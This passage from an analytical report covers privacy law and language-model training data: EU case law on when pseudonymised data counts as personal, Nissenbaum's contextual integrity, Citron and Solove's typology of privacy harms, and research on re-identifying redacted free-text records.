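According to the court's press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest* (2016), such an address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the court thought the government had such means because it could get the provider's records through legal channels after a cyberattack. The court also said that a means of identification doesn't count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that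 the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

*Breyer* shows that data can be personal for a holder that lacks the name. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU considered whether data remains personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it when another organisation can.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and transferred the bank's shares to Banco Santander. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each had a random 33-digit code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. The holder separates the data from the information that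 reveals whose it is, but keeps that information.

Several people who had commented complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them in June 2020 and reprimanded the SRB. The SRB asked for a review, and the EDPS issued a revised decision that November, which a lower court annulled in 2023. The EDPS appealed. The case falls under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) notes in *Between Nuance and Caution* that the regulation's definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.

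The CJEU decided that an opinion necessarily relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking (press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). Nobody has to analyse the opinion's content or effects to establish that link. This would apply to much of what people type into chatbots.

The court also rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is personal for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the SRB's safeguards or identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking with other data.

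The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their data. The duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who everyone was. Whether Deloitte could later identify them did not affect this duty. The CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

The judgment also matters for any company that passes text on. If a holder can't identify anyone from the data but gives it to somebody who reasonably could, the court treats the data as personal for that transfer and for what the recipient does with it.

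### One transcript, three holders

Suppose the teacher from Text A sees a doctor, and the hospital records and transcribes the appointment. A filter then removes the identifiers and the hospital adds a random code. One line, spoken by the doctor, now reads:

> So, [PERSON], you teach physics at the girls' school in [PLACE], you start chemotherapy after half-term, and the head doesn't know.

The hospital keeps a table that links codes to patients. It sends the transcript to a vendor that writes appointment summaries. Later it gives the transcript, without the code, to a company that trains language models.

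Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, the hospital decides once what to remove from the transcript. It would probably have to delete "after half-term", because HHS treats any detail more specific than a year as part of a date. It would also have to remove the job if it knew that the school had only one physics teacher and that this identified the patient. The random code can stay as long as the hospital doesn't derive it from patient information or reveal how to reverse it. Once these conditions are met, the transcript is outside HIPAA for all three holders, including the hospital, unless the hospital re-identifies the patient.

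Under the EU test, the transcript is personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the table. The hospital must tell patients at the outset that their words will go to the vendor and, if it already plans to share them for training, to the developer.

The vendor's position is less certain. It doesn't have the table, but it may have other information that identifies the patient. If it also runs the hospital's booking system, for example, it could compare the time of the recording with the list of appointments, and the transcript would be personal data for the vendor too. Even without such information, the vendor is a processor under the GDPR because it works on the hospital's instructions. Stalla-Bourdillon points out that the EDPS raised this argument about Deloitte and that the CJEU declined to examine it. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises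 that a processor can't rely on its own inability to identify people, so a cautious vendor would treat the transcript as personal data.

The model developer has neither the table nor the code, and it doesn't work for the hospital. But it has a copy of much of the public web, which may include staff pages from girls' schools, and models that can search and compare text with little effort. Masking the place name helps protect the teacher, since many towns have a girls' school. But if another line of the transcript mentions a local river or bus route, the developer might narrow the possible schools to one. The legal answer depends on how often such attacks succeed, which is an empirical question. If the developer then publishes its training data, it also has to consider everyone who might download it, including the teacher's colleagues.

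The filter produced the same text in all three cases. A detector's F1 score can't show whether its output is anonymous under EU law, because that depends on what the holder of the text knows and who receives it next.

### Arguments over a holder-relative definition

The CJEU argues for considering each holder separately mainly from the wording of the law, which asks which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. That question would be pointless if pseudonymised data were always personal for everyone. The court also reasons that some duties, such as informing the people concerned, require an organisation to know who they are, so it makes little sense to impose them on an organisation that cannot find out. If coded data carries the same obligations as named data, recipients also have less reason to ask for codes instead of names.

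EDPS (2025) argued that the data was personal because the SRB could identify the authors, and that Deloitte's lack of access to the table could not change that. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, supported the appeal. It was concerned that an organisation could put data outside the law's scope simply by giving it to somebody without the key. The recipient could then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction, even if this put the people in it at serious risk.

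The court's rule about onward transfers resolves much of this objection, because a recipient that publishes the data has to consider what readers could do with it. But Stalla-Bourdillon finds a gap in the rule, which covers only the recipients that a holder expects. Someone who steals the transcripts from the vendor may be much better at identifying people than the vendor is. She prefers the British regulator's approach of testing what a motivated intruder could do.

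She is also concerned that a company can harm people without finding out who they are. It might distinguish one user from the others and treat that user worse, as in the earlier example of a company that sets a price using the mention of chemotherapy. She suggests that where the potential for harm is significant, the legal test should be only whether the data distinguishes individuals from one another, not whether anyone could attach a name. That would bring the test closer to premise 3, which concerns harm rather than identity. Far more data would also count as personal, including most chat logs that keep each user's messages together.

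The holder-relative approach seems defensible for a recipient with a narrow task, no other data about the people and no plans to pass the text on. It is much harder to defend for a company that holds a large share of the public web. The disagreement is therefore largely about whose abilities to count and who has to prove that identification is unlikely. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the judgment as placing the burden of proof on whoever claims the data is anonymous.

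### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether information counts as personal data depends on who holds it. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Under the draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

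The second part departs from the CJEU's judgment. If the vendor can't identify the teacher but passes the transcript to a data broker that can, the vendor is transferring personal data under the judgment, but arguably not under the Commission's draft.

Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that the change would make large categories of advertising data formally non-personal, leaving hostile actors free to exploit it further along the chain of data brokers, and that the legal uncertainty would hurt small firms more than large ones with big legal departments. The security argument is strongest against the draft's treatment of later recipients. It is weaker against the CJEU's version, under which data protection law still covers a transfer if the buyer can identify people.

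White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments in the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data instead of the Commission's new one, and to add standards for pseudonymisation. The EDPB and the EDPS had opposed the Commission's change in a joint opinion, and the EDPS's head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

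Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, is more sceptical about the Council's text. He writes that it appears to leave the definition of personal data unchanged, but that the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make AI training easier. The EDPB would provide technical and legal advice on applying these rules, so their effect may depend heavily on that advice.

The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then, and Rudl reports that it was due to do so in February 2027. The *Ranking* by noyb (2026) analyses more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy provisions. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after Parliament agrees its position, and until they finish, the current definition and the CJEU's reading of it remain the law.

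Another provision in the Council's text could matter more to AI developers than the definition. It would let them train models on personal data without pseudonymising it, relying on their "legitimate interest", though people would keep the right to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says this would put AI companies' profits ahead of a fundamental right and that the text's safeguards add nothing to existing law. If the provision passes, developers would gain less from showing that a transcript is anonymous, because they could often use it anyway.

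### Do model weights contain personal data?

The same definition has led to a dispute over whether a model's weights contain personal data. The weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine the model's output. If the weights contain personal data, everyone who stores a copy has duties under the GDPR, and people might be able to demand that a developer correct or delete the data about them.

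The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that the models do not contain personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, and the weights record statistical relationships among those tokens. A fragment of a surname carries no information about any individual, and in Hamburg's view nothing in the weights refers to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a customer number can. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. The authority accepted that the GDPR covers training on personal data, as well as the prompts and outputs of a system that uses the model. People could exercise their rights over the prompts and outputs, but not over the weights.

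The EDPB took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The developer must consider all means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and document its evidence.

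Hamburg's argument about tokens is not enough by itself. A compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, but a compressed list of patients is still personal data for anyone who can open it. The argument works only if extracting personal data from a model differs from opening a file. It might differ because the model composes a plausible answer that is only correct by chance, or because extraction takes so much effort that it fails the test from *Breyer*. Hamburg argues that attacks on models may require disproportionate effort, but the effort depends on the model and the available methods, so this can't support a rule for all models.

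The EDPB's position assumes only that some models retain personal data in a form that people can realistically extract. That is hard to deny, at least for public figures, because OpenAI itself says that responses may include personal information about people who appear often on the public internet. But the position depends on regulators being able to measure the likelihood of extraction, and a developer can't easily prove that no prompt will ever extract personal data. Experiments on memorisation provide most of the relevant evidence.

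In 2024, California's legislature amended the state's privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. Like the EDPB's rule, this one depends on what a model can output rather than how its weights store the information.

Filtering the training data helps a developer under either rule, but only for the kinds of information the filter removes. If a model can't reproduce the phone number in Text B but readily outputs details of a named private person's illness, its developer would still struggle to call the model anonymous.

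## Contextual integrity and the meaning of privacy harm

Legal definitions of personal data determine when the law applies. They don't explain why a patient can share a diagnosis with a doctor without anyone objecting, yet the same diagnosis can harm the patient if the doctor shares it with the patient's employer. The diagnosis, the patient and any name on the file are the same in both cases.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) explained the difference in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under her theory of contextual integrity, people respect each other's privacy when information flows according to the norms of the context in which someone shared it. She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009), a set of lecture slides on her article, lists three principles she found in American privacy law: limits on intrusive government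 agents, on access to sensitive information, and on entry into private spaces. A company that films people in a shopping street breaks none of these principles, though many people object to being filmed. The political philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that different spheres of life have their own rules for distributing goods, and Nissenbaum applied this idea to information.

Helen Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* develops the theory of contextual integrity at length. She argues that people care mostly about whether information flows appropriately, and she denies that privacy is a right to secrecy or to control information about oneself.

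### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information with five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it concerns
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a phone number
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it flows, such as confidentiality, consent or notice

In contextual integrity, senders, recipients and subjects have roles, such as doctor, employer or patient, within a context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) defines a context by its purposes, roles, types of information, norms and transmission principles. The purpose is the reason society has the context. Healthcare, for example, exists to keep people healthy, and confidentiality serves that purpose because patients who trust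 their doctors tell them more.

A norm specifies all five parameters. For example, a doctor (sender) may give a specialist (recipient) a patient's (subject) test results (type) in confidence and for treatment (transmission principle). Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that leaving out any parameter makes the analysis inconclusive. "Health data is private" specifies only a type, so it doesn't distinguish between giving the results to the specialist and giving them to an employer.

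Most identifier filters follow similarly incomplete rules. "Mask phone numbers" specifies only a type of information. OpenAI's Privacy Filter also distinguishes between subjects, since it is meant to mark only private people's details, but it has no setting for who will read the text or why.

### A norm written in logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, turned part of the theory into formal logic, so that a computer could check messages against norms. A positive norm permits a flow that meets its conditions. A negative norm forbids a flow unless some requirement holds. If a context has positive norms P₁ to Pₙ and negative norms N₁ to Nₘ, a flow is acceptable when this formula is true:

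(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ … ∧ Nₘ)

The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", so the flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) found that this structure fits American privacy law. For example, HIPAA has a positive norm that lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, and a negative norm that requires the patient's authorisation for most disclosures of psychotherapy notes. A hospital that sends those notes to another clinic for treatment without authorisation breaks the law, even though it satisfies the positive norm.

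In a notation close to that of Barth and colleagues, a negative norm that protects the teacher in Text A would be:

inrole(p₁, doctor) ∧ inrole(p₂, employer of q) ∧ inrole(q, patient) ∧ (t ∈ health information) → previously consents(q, p₁, p₂, t)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient, q the subject and t the type of information. The part before the arrow describes the flows that the norm governs, and the part after it is the transmission principle. If the teacher's doctor tells the head about the chemotherapy without consent, the conditions before the arrow hold but the requirement after it isn't met, so the flow breaches the norm. If the doctor tells the hospital pharmacist, the norm doesn't apply, because the pharmacist isn't the teacher's employer. That message still needs a positive norm to permit it, such as one that lets doctors inform the people who treat a patient.

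When a norm includes the word "previously", the computer has to check earlier events as well as the current message. Other norms create future duties. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital that may list a patient in a coma in its directory without asking, but must offer the patient the chance to opt out once that becomes practicable.

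The formula assumes that someone has already identified what each message contains. Datta and colleagues have the sender tag every message with the types of information it contains and the people that information is about. For free text, a detector would have to supply these tags. The right tag for Text A is "cancer treatment, about the teacher", and an identifier detector has no such label.

### Changing one parameter at a time

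The teacher in Text A writes to a chatbot to ask about sick leave. The teacher is both sender and subject, the chatbot company is the recipient, the information is a job and a course of cancer treatment, and the transmission principle is that the company uses the message to answer the question. Most people would probably find this flow acceptable. Changing one parameter can change that judgement:

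| Parameter changed | New flow | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The head teacher receives the message | Inappropriate, since the teacher wants the head not to know yet |
| Sender | A colleague who promised to tell nobody types it in | Inappropriate, because it breaks the promise |
| Subject | The teacher writes about a pupil's chemotherapy instead | Doubtful, since the family told the school in confidence |
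| Type | The message mentions a dental check-up instead | Appropriate, with little at stake if it spreads |
| Transmission principle | The company uses the message to choose advertisements | Inappropriate if the teacher shared it only to get an answer |

As long as nobody adds a name or a number, an identifier detector marks nothing in any of these messages.

In Text B, by contrast, nobody has reason to object to the clinic's page as it stands. If the type of information changes from the doctor's work number to her home number, the clinic has probably wronged her. If the subject changes from a doctor to a patient, the page reveals that a named person attends the clinic. If someone copies the doctor's work number into a post that urges readers to abuse her, the digits are the same but the condition under which people receive them is very different. A general phone-number rule would mark the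 number in every case.

The table simplifies somewhat, because the parameters aren't fully independent. If the recipient is a friend instead of a doctor, for example, the transmission principle usually changes too. A doctor has a professional duty of confidence, while a friend might expect to hear confidences and share some in return.

### Identifiers and appropriate flows

Whether a text contains an identifier and whether its flow is appropriate are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

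| | Appropriate flow | Inappropriate flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifier present** | The clinic publishes the doctor's work number for patients | A post gives the doctor's home number and urges readers to harass her |
| **No identifier** | The teacher sends Text A to an anonymous cancer advice line | Someone forwards Text A to the head teacher |

An identifier filter handles the harassing post and the message to the advice line correctly, but it damages the clinic's page and lets the forwarded message through. The table shows that all four combinations exist, but how often each occurs would have to be measured.

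The clinic's page is a counterexample to premise 4, that what the detector flags would do harm if it stayed in the training data. Still, removing one doctor's phone number makes little difference to a language model. The premise also fits some identifiers much better than others. Hardly anyone has a good reason to send a stranger a password or a bank account number, so a filter that removes them will usually remove something harmful.

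The head can recognise the physics teacher from the forwarded message, so premise 2 fails. The message therefore doesn't test premise 3, that text nobody can tie to a person cannot harm that person. Testing it requires anonymous text. Suppose an editor cuts Text A to "a teacher starts chemotherapy soon and hasn't told the head", and nobody can work out who wrote it.

Under contextual integrity, some uses of that sentence can still be inappropriate, because the norms refer to roles and the sentence still concerns a patient. If the teacher wrote it to an advice line that promised not to show messages to anyone, publishing it breaks that promise. But many contexts accept anonymous reuse. Doctors publish case reports without names, and HIPAA allows hospitals to share de-identified records. A transmission principle can allow sharing only when anything that identifies the patient has been removed,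 and a thorough filter is then part of what makes the flow appropriate. Premise 3 is therefore a reasonable working rule for much medical research. It's less reliable when people were promised a single reader or purpose, or when a company can act on an account without knowing whose it is.

Identifier filters help least when the recipient already knows who is speaking. Suppose the teacher asks an AI assistant to email the head and request two weeks' leave. The email should include the teacher's name, which the head already knows and needs in order to grant the leave. The harm would come from mentioning chemotherapy, which may have come up in earlier conversations with the assistant. A filter that masked the name but left the reason would make the request unusable and still reveal the treatment. The first three premises concern whether someone can connect a text to a person, which the head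 can already do here.

### Breached norms and harms

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results of comparing an information flow with existing norms. The flow may conform, which ends the analysis. It may breach a norm, which is a prima facie violation, meaning that the breach is wrong unless there is a good reason for it. Or no norm may cover the flow, which they call a lacuna.

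A flow that breaches a norm, or that no norm covers (a lacuna), calls for evaluation on three levels. The first is who gains and who loses, including shifts in power. The second is political and moral principles such as autonomy, fairness and democracy, and the third is whether the flow serves the purposes of the context. Barth and colleagues' formula is stricter about lacunae, because it prohibits any flow that no positive norm covers.

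Shvartzshnaider and Duddu use an example from Nissenbaum to show why the evaluation matters. American physicians must report certain diseases to the authorities. Some patients may see this as a breach of confidence, but it serves public health, which is one of the purposes of healthcare.

Whether an information flow follows a legitimate norm does not determine whether it causes harm. A patient whose doctor properly reports an infection may lose wages while isolating. A hospital clerk who reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and forgets it has breached a norm without affecting the neighbour's life.

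The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove set out a typology of damage in *Privacy Harms* (2022). It has seven main types. The examples below apply them to the teacher and the doctor, and assume a filter that removes every identifier:

| Type of harm | Example | Would the filter prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A man finds the doctor's home address and attacks her | Yes, unless he has another source |
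| Economic | A company charges the teacher more after reading about the chemotherapy | No, if it knows the account |
| Reputational | Colleagues spread a rumour that the teacher can't cope with the job | Only if no colleague recognises the message |
| Psychological | The teacher is distressed to learn that strangers read it | Partly, since they don't know who wrote it |
| Autonomy | The teacher stops asking about the illness for fear of being read | Only if the teacher knows about the filter and trusts it |
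| Discrimination | The head promotes someone healthy instead | No, if the head recognises the teacher |
| Relationship | The teacher no longer confides in a doctor who told the head | No, because the head knew whom the doctor meant |

Citron and Solove define autonomy harms broadly enough to include thwarted expectations and loss of control over one's information, as well as manipulation and coercion. On that view, the curious clerk may have harmed the neighbour after all, since the neighbour expected the file to stay closed.

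Courts have often required evidence of harm beyond a legal violation. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked people's files as possible matches for terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court found a concrete injury for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses, but none for the other 6,332, whose misleading files had stayed with the bureau. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU decided that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must show damage, though it doesn't have to be serious.

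Citron and Solove reply that whether a claimant should have to prove harm depends on the purpose of the lawsuit. If the purpose is compensation, the court must know what harm to compensate. If it is to deter companies from breaking the rules, requiring proof of harm defeats that purpose, particularly when a company harms millions of people slightly and none of them has lost enough to sue over.

An evaluation of a filter should count breaches that cause no damage, but separately from harms. These breaches matter because damage may come later and because the people affected often never learn who read their words. But calling every breach a harm would erase the difference between a clerk who reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity and one who sells it to the neighbour's employer. It would also make the claim that a filter prevents harm very hard to test, since any unexpected reader would refute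 it.

Solove takes the emphasis on harm further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). Many privacy laws give extra protection to categories of sensitive data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. He argues that these categories are arbitrary and have unclear boundaries, and that companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, so nearly all personal data could fall into a protected category. He wants the law to regulate personal data according to how organisations use it and how much harm or risk that use creates.

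Solove's argument applies at least as strongly to lists of identifiers, because "phone number" is an even cruder guide to harm than "health information." Nissenbaum would agree that the type of data is a poor guide to privacy harm, but she starts from the norms of a context, while Solove starts from consequences. The clerk who forgets the file is therefore a harder case for her theory than for his.

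Categories are still practical because a program can check whether a string is a phone number. It can't check what a stranger will do with the number next year, so a filter has to rely on some proxy for harm. Solove's argument supports choosing proxies that track harm closely, and using different ones for a public training corpus than for a private chat.

### Unjust norms and new technologies

Existing norms may deserve no respect. In many workplaces, custom discourages people from telling each other what they earn, which can help an employer hide unequal pay. A theory that simply enforced custom would favor the employer. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are justified but allows a new practice to override them for good reasons. Radics lists the values Nissenbaum weighs: preventing harm, reducing inequality in who holds information, autonomy and freedom, important relationships, and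 democracy and other social values. Employees who publish their salaries could appeal to several of these.

Critics reply that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. Diamantis collects several of their arguments in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Michael Birnhack objects that many stages of the analysis require value judgements that depend on who makes them, and James Rule argues that conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue that an analysis based on norms can overlook the needs of vulnerable people. Nissenbaum's reply shows that the theory isn't tied to the status quo. But the evaluation lists which values to consider without saying how much weight to give each, so two people who rank equality and confidentiality differently can both apply it faithfully and still disagree.

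New technologies pose a further problem because people haven't had time to develop norms for them. As Diamantis explains, those applying contextual integrity then look for an older context with similar roles and types of information. Scholars once compared search engines with public libraries and concluded that a search company should treat queries as a librarian treats borrowing records.

Who may read Text A depends largely on what the chatbot is compared to, and the same chatbot can serve as a doctor, a helpline and a notebook within an hour. If it resembles a doctor, hardly anyone outside the conversation should read the message. If it resembles a helpline that records calls to train its staff, a reviewer may read the message as long as the user knew this could happen. If it resembles a notebook, nobody else should see the message.

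Diamantis expects companies to benefit from this freedom in court. They can pay for experts, argue the same point in case after case, and present whichever comparison suits them, while an individual usually appears once. He concludes that even judges who applied the theory sincerely would gradually narrow what privacy protects. He offers no alternative and accepts that every other theory may be worse. His argument is about how the theory works in court and doesn't show that it is wrong about what privacy is. A developer that writes its own filter policy has even more freedom than a litigant, because nobody argues the other side.

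### Disagreement and the use of proxies

Studies with annotators have also measured disagreement about particular flows. Under contextual integrity, a majority vote doesn't settle whether a flow is appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu distinguish individuals' preferences from norms, which serve a social purpose and may go against what some people want. For example, a survey showing that most patients dislike disease reporting wouldn't show that reporting is wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu regard surveys as a starting point and would have researchers, officials and industry settle contested norms by deliberation.

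People may also agree on a norm but dispute the facts, such as whether a visitor to a hospital is there as a patient. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), a project report, describes how Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum accommodated such disagreements by adding a layer of interpretation to their formal model, between the norms and the recorded state of the world.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mainly object that researchers on language models cite the theory without applying it. They reduce it to four tenets: privacy is appropriate flow; appropriate flows conform to privacy norms; five parameters define a flow; and the three-level evaluation tests whether a norm is legitimate. They then checked nine works that use the theory to study or protect privacy in language models. Seven specified all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured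 things such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of the law. None of the nine tested flows against actual norms or used the three-level evaluation.

These works relied on substitutes for norms, mainly statutes and surveys. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained models on cases generated from clauses of HIPAA. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a law can permit something that violates privacy, such as photographing a stranger on a train. DeYoung and colleagues (2010) call a clause a "norm" once they have put it into logic, but don't claim that it captures an appropriate social norm.

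The criticism is fair when applied to what researchers may claim. A model that predicts how a court would apply HIPAA could be very useful to a hospital, but its accuracy is weak evidence of whether patients would find a disclosure appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is still valuable, and ask researchers to describe it as inspired by the theory. Their own standard is very demanding, however, because a filter cannot consult a panel of experts while a user waits for an answer. People would have to do the evaluation beforehand and give the filter the resulting norms, much as Barth and colleagues' logic requires.

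### What a machine can see of a context

Even when the norms are settled, a program may lack the facts it needs to apply them. Logs can show who sent a message and when, but not whether the sender's purpose was treatment or whether a doctor honestly suspected a crime. Datta and colleagues let each statement in their logic be true, false or unknown. Their program checks what it can and returns the unresolved conditions, which may become checkable later or go to a human auditor.

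Much of a privacy law can still be enforced with little human attention. DeYoung and colleagues formalised the parts of HIPAA and of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, that govern information sharing. They estimated that an organisation could enforce 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of the 15 Gramm-Leach-Bliley clauses with little or no auditing of each transmission.

Those figures are based on the assumption that an organisation records roles and purposes. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that social networks have no well-defined contexts or explicit roles, and that unwritten norms govern what people share. Context is even harder to define for general-purpose chatbots, because it can change from one message to the next. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than three-quarters proposed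 methods meant for any use of a language model. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were also meant for general chatbot use.

They recommend building systems for particular applications instead. A hospital that uses a model only to write discharge letters knows in advance who sends the information, who receives it and why. It can decide once that the letter to the family doctor should include the diagnosis and that the note for the employer should give only the dates of absence. A general chatbot has to work out the recipient and the purpose from the conversation, and neither appears in Text A.

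## Re-identification after identifiers are removed

Re-identification means working out who a text is about after its identifiers have been removed. According to premise 2, nobody can do this. Whether that is true depends on how many people fit the remaining details and on what the reader already knows about those people.

### Counting the people who fit a text

The anonymity set of a text is the group of people it could be about, given everything it reveals. If a message reveals only that the writer is a dentist, the set contains every dentist, and each further detail makes it smaller.

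Text A, the physics teacher's message, shows how quickly this happens. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the reader knows which city the writer lives in, and the city has 150 physics teachers. A tenth of them teach at girls' schools, and one adult in 300 starts chemotherapy in a given year. The expected number of people who fit all of this is:

150 × 1/10 × 1/300 = 0.05

This number is an average, so twenty cities like this one would together have about one such teacher a year. If Text A is truthful, this city has at least one, and the remaining question is whether it has others. Fourteen other physics teachers work at the city's girls' schools, and the chance that none of them starts chemotherapy that year is (299/300)¹⁴, or about 95%. An expected number far below one therefore means that the writer is probably the only match. If the expected number were 50, many other people would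 match too.

Although the teacher is the only match, naming them takes auxiliary information, which is whatever an attacker already knows or can look up. A stranger could collect the fifteen names from school websites but couldn't learn there who has cancer, and would be left with fifteen candidates. A colleague knows which school "here" refers to, and it may have only two physics teachers. A receptionist at the cancer clinic could find the teacher in the appointment list. The message has a different anonymity set for each of these readers.

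Multiplying the shares is also accurate only if the details are independent. If they aren't, the estimate can be too low or too high. Cancer, for example, becomes more common with age. If the teachers at these schools are mostly in their fifties and the true rate among them is one in 100, the expected number is 0.15 instead of 0.05. The error is larger when one detail nearly implies another. Suppose a teacher mentions being 61 and having taught for 38 years, and each detail fits 15 of the 150 teachers. Multiplication gives 1.5 people, but most 61-year-old teachers have taught for decades, so the true number could be 10 or 12. Multiplication can also make people look less unusual than they are. About half of adults are men, but far fewer than half of midwives are, so using the share for all adults would overestimate the number of male midwives.

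Data holders use the same idea to decide whether they can release a table. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. With k = 5, a hospital's table could include five teachers in their forties from one town, but not just one. The hospital meets this standard by making entries vaguer, for example by changing "physics teacher" to "teacher" and "43" to "40–49".

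This hides which record belongs to whom, but it may not hide what the record says. If all five teachers have cancer, anyone who knows that a friend is among them learns the diagnosis. The method also requires data in columns, which free text lacks. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can express the same fact in many ways, which makes it hard to define a consistent set of quasi-identifiers. An editor could change Text A to "I teach at a school here and start medical treatment soon", which might fit hundreds of people in the city. That change would also make the text less useful as a question to a chatbot, because advice about sick leave may depend on the treatment.

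### Early attacks on tables

Research on re-identification began with tabular data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known results. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later showed that a few film preferences could link anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles.

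Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 and got a lower figure, 63%. In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

Sweeney's and Golle's percentages measure how many people are unique. An attacker could name at most that many people from those details, and perhaps fewer, because the attacker's source of names may not cover everyone. In 2011, Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed the published attacks and found 14. On average, the attackers had re-identified about a quarter of the records, but the data holder had followed an existing de-identification standard in only two of the 14 cases. In one of those two, which involved health data, the attackers re-identified 0.013% of the records.

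So for a long time the evidence was compatible with premise 2, provided the holder de-identified the data properly. But most of it involved tabular data and attackers who had to match records by hand or with purpose-built programs.

### Finding a record from three known facts

Xin and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows a few facts about someone could learn more from redacted free-text records. They gave the attacker three reworded facts chosen at random from a person's record. A search program looked for each fact in the redacted records and chose the record that matched most often. A language model then compared this record with the person's original, claim by claim, and scored how much of the original information it still contained.

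Xin and colleagues' main dataset was MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, each describing a patient. After Microsoft's commercial redaction tool had processed the descriptions, 74% of the information was still available to an attacker. They conclude that such tools give a false sense of privacy.

Without redaction, the same attack scored 85%, short of 100% because the search program sometimes chose the wrong record. The tool reduced the score by 11 percentage points, to 74%. In another comparison in the same paper, with separately measured scores, the attack recovered 76% without redaction and 70% with it. An attacker with only the three facts and no dataset to search scored 20%.

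Most of what remained was medical content that the tool was never meant to remove. Xin and colleagues list the history of the illness and the test results among the categories that survived. They also found that the tool removed 99% of the identifiers it could recognise. A language model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly from the redacted descriptions, compared with 69% from the originals and 44% without any description. That would suit a hospital sharing notes for research, because the researchers need the medical content. In an appendix, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their score suits some kinds of information better than others, which matters particularly in comparisons with methods designed to remove PII.

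The rate at which the attacker found the right record is a better test of premise 2. Redaction reduced it from 92% to 79%, but the size of the drop depended on what the attacker knew. The rate fell from 91% to 62% when the attacker knew the first three facts in a description, which are often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the kind of thing a neighbour might know. It fell only from 90% to 82% when the attacker knew the last three, which tend to be details such as laboratory results.

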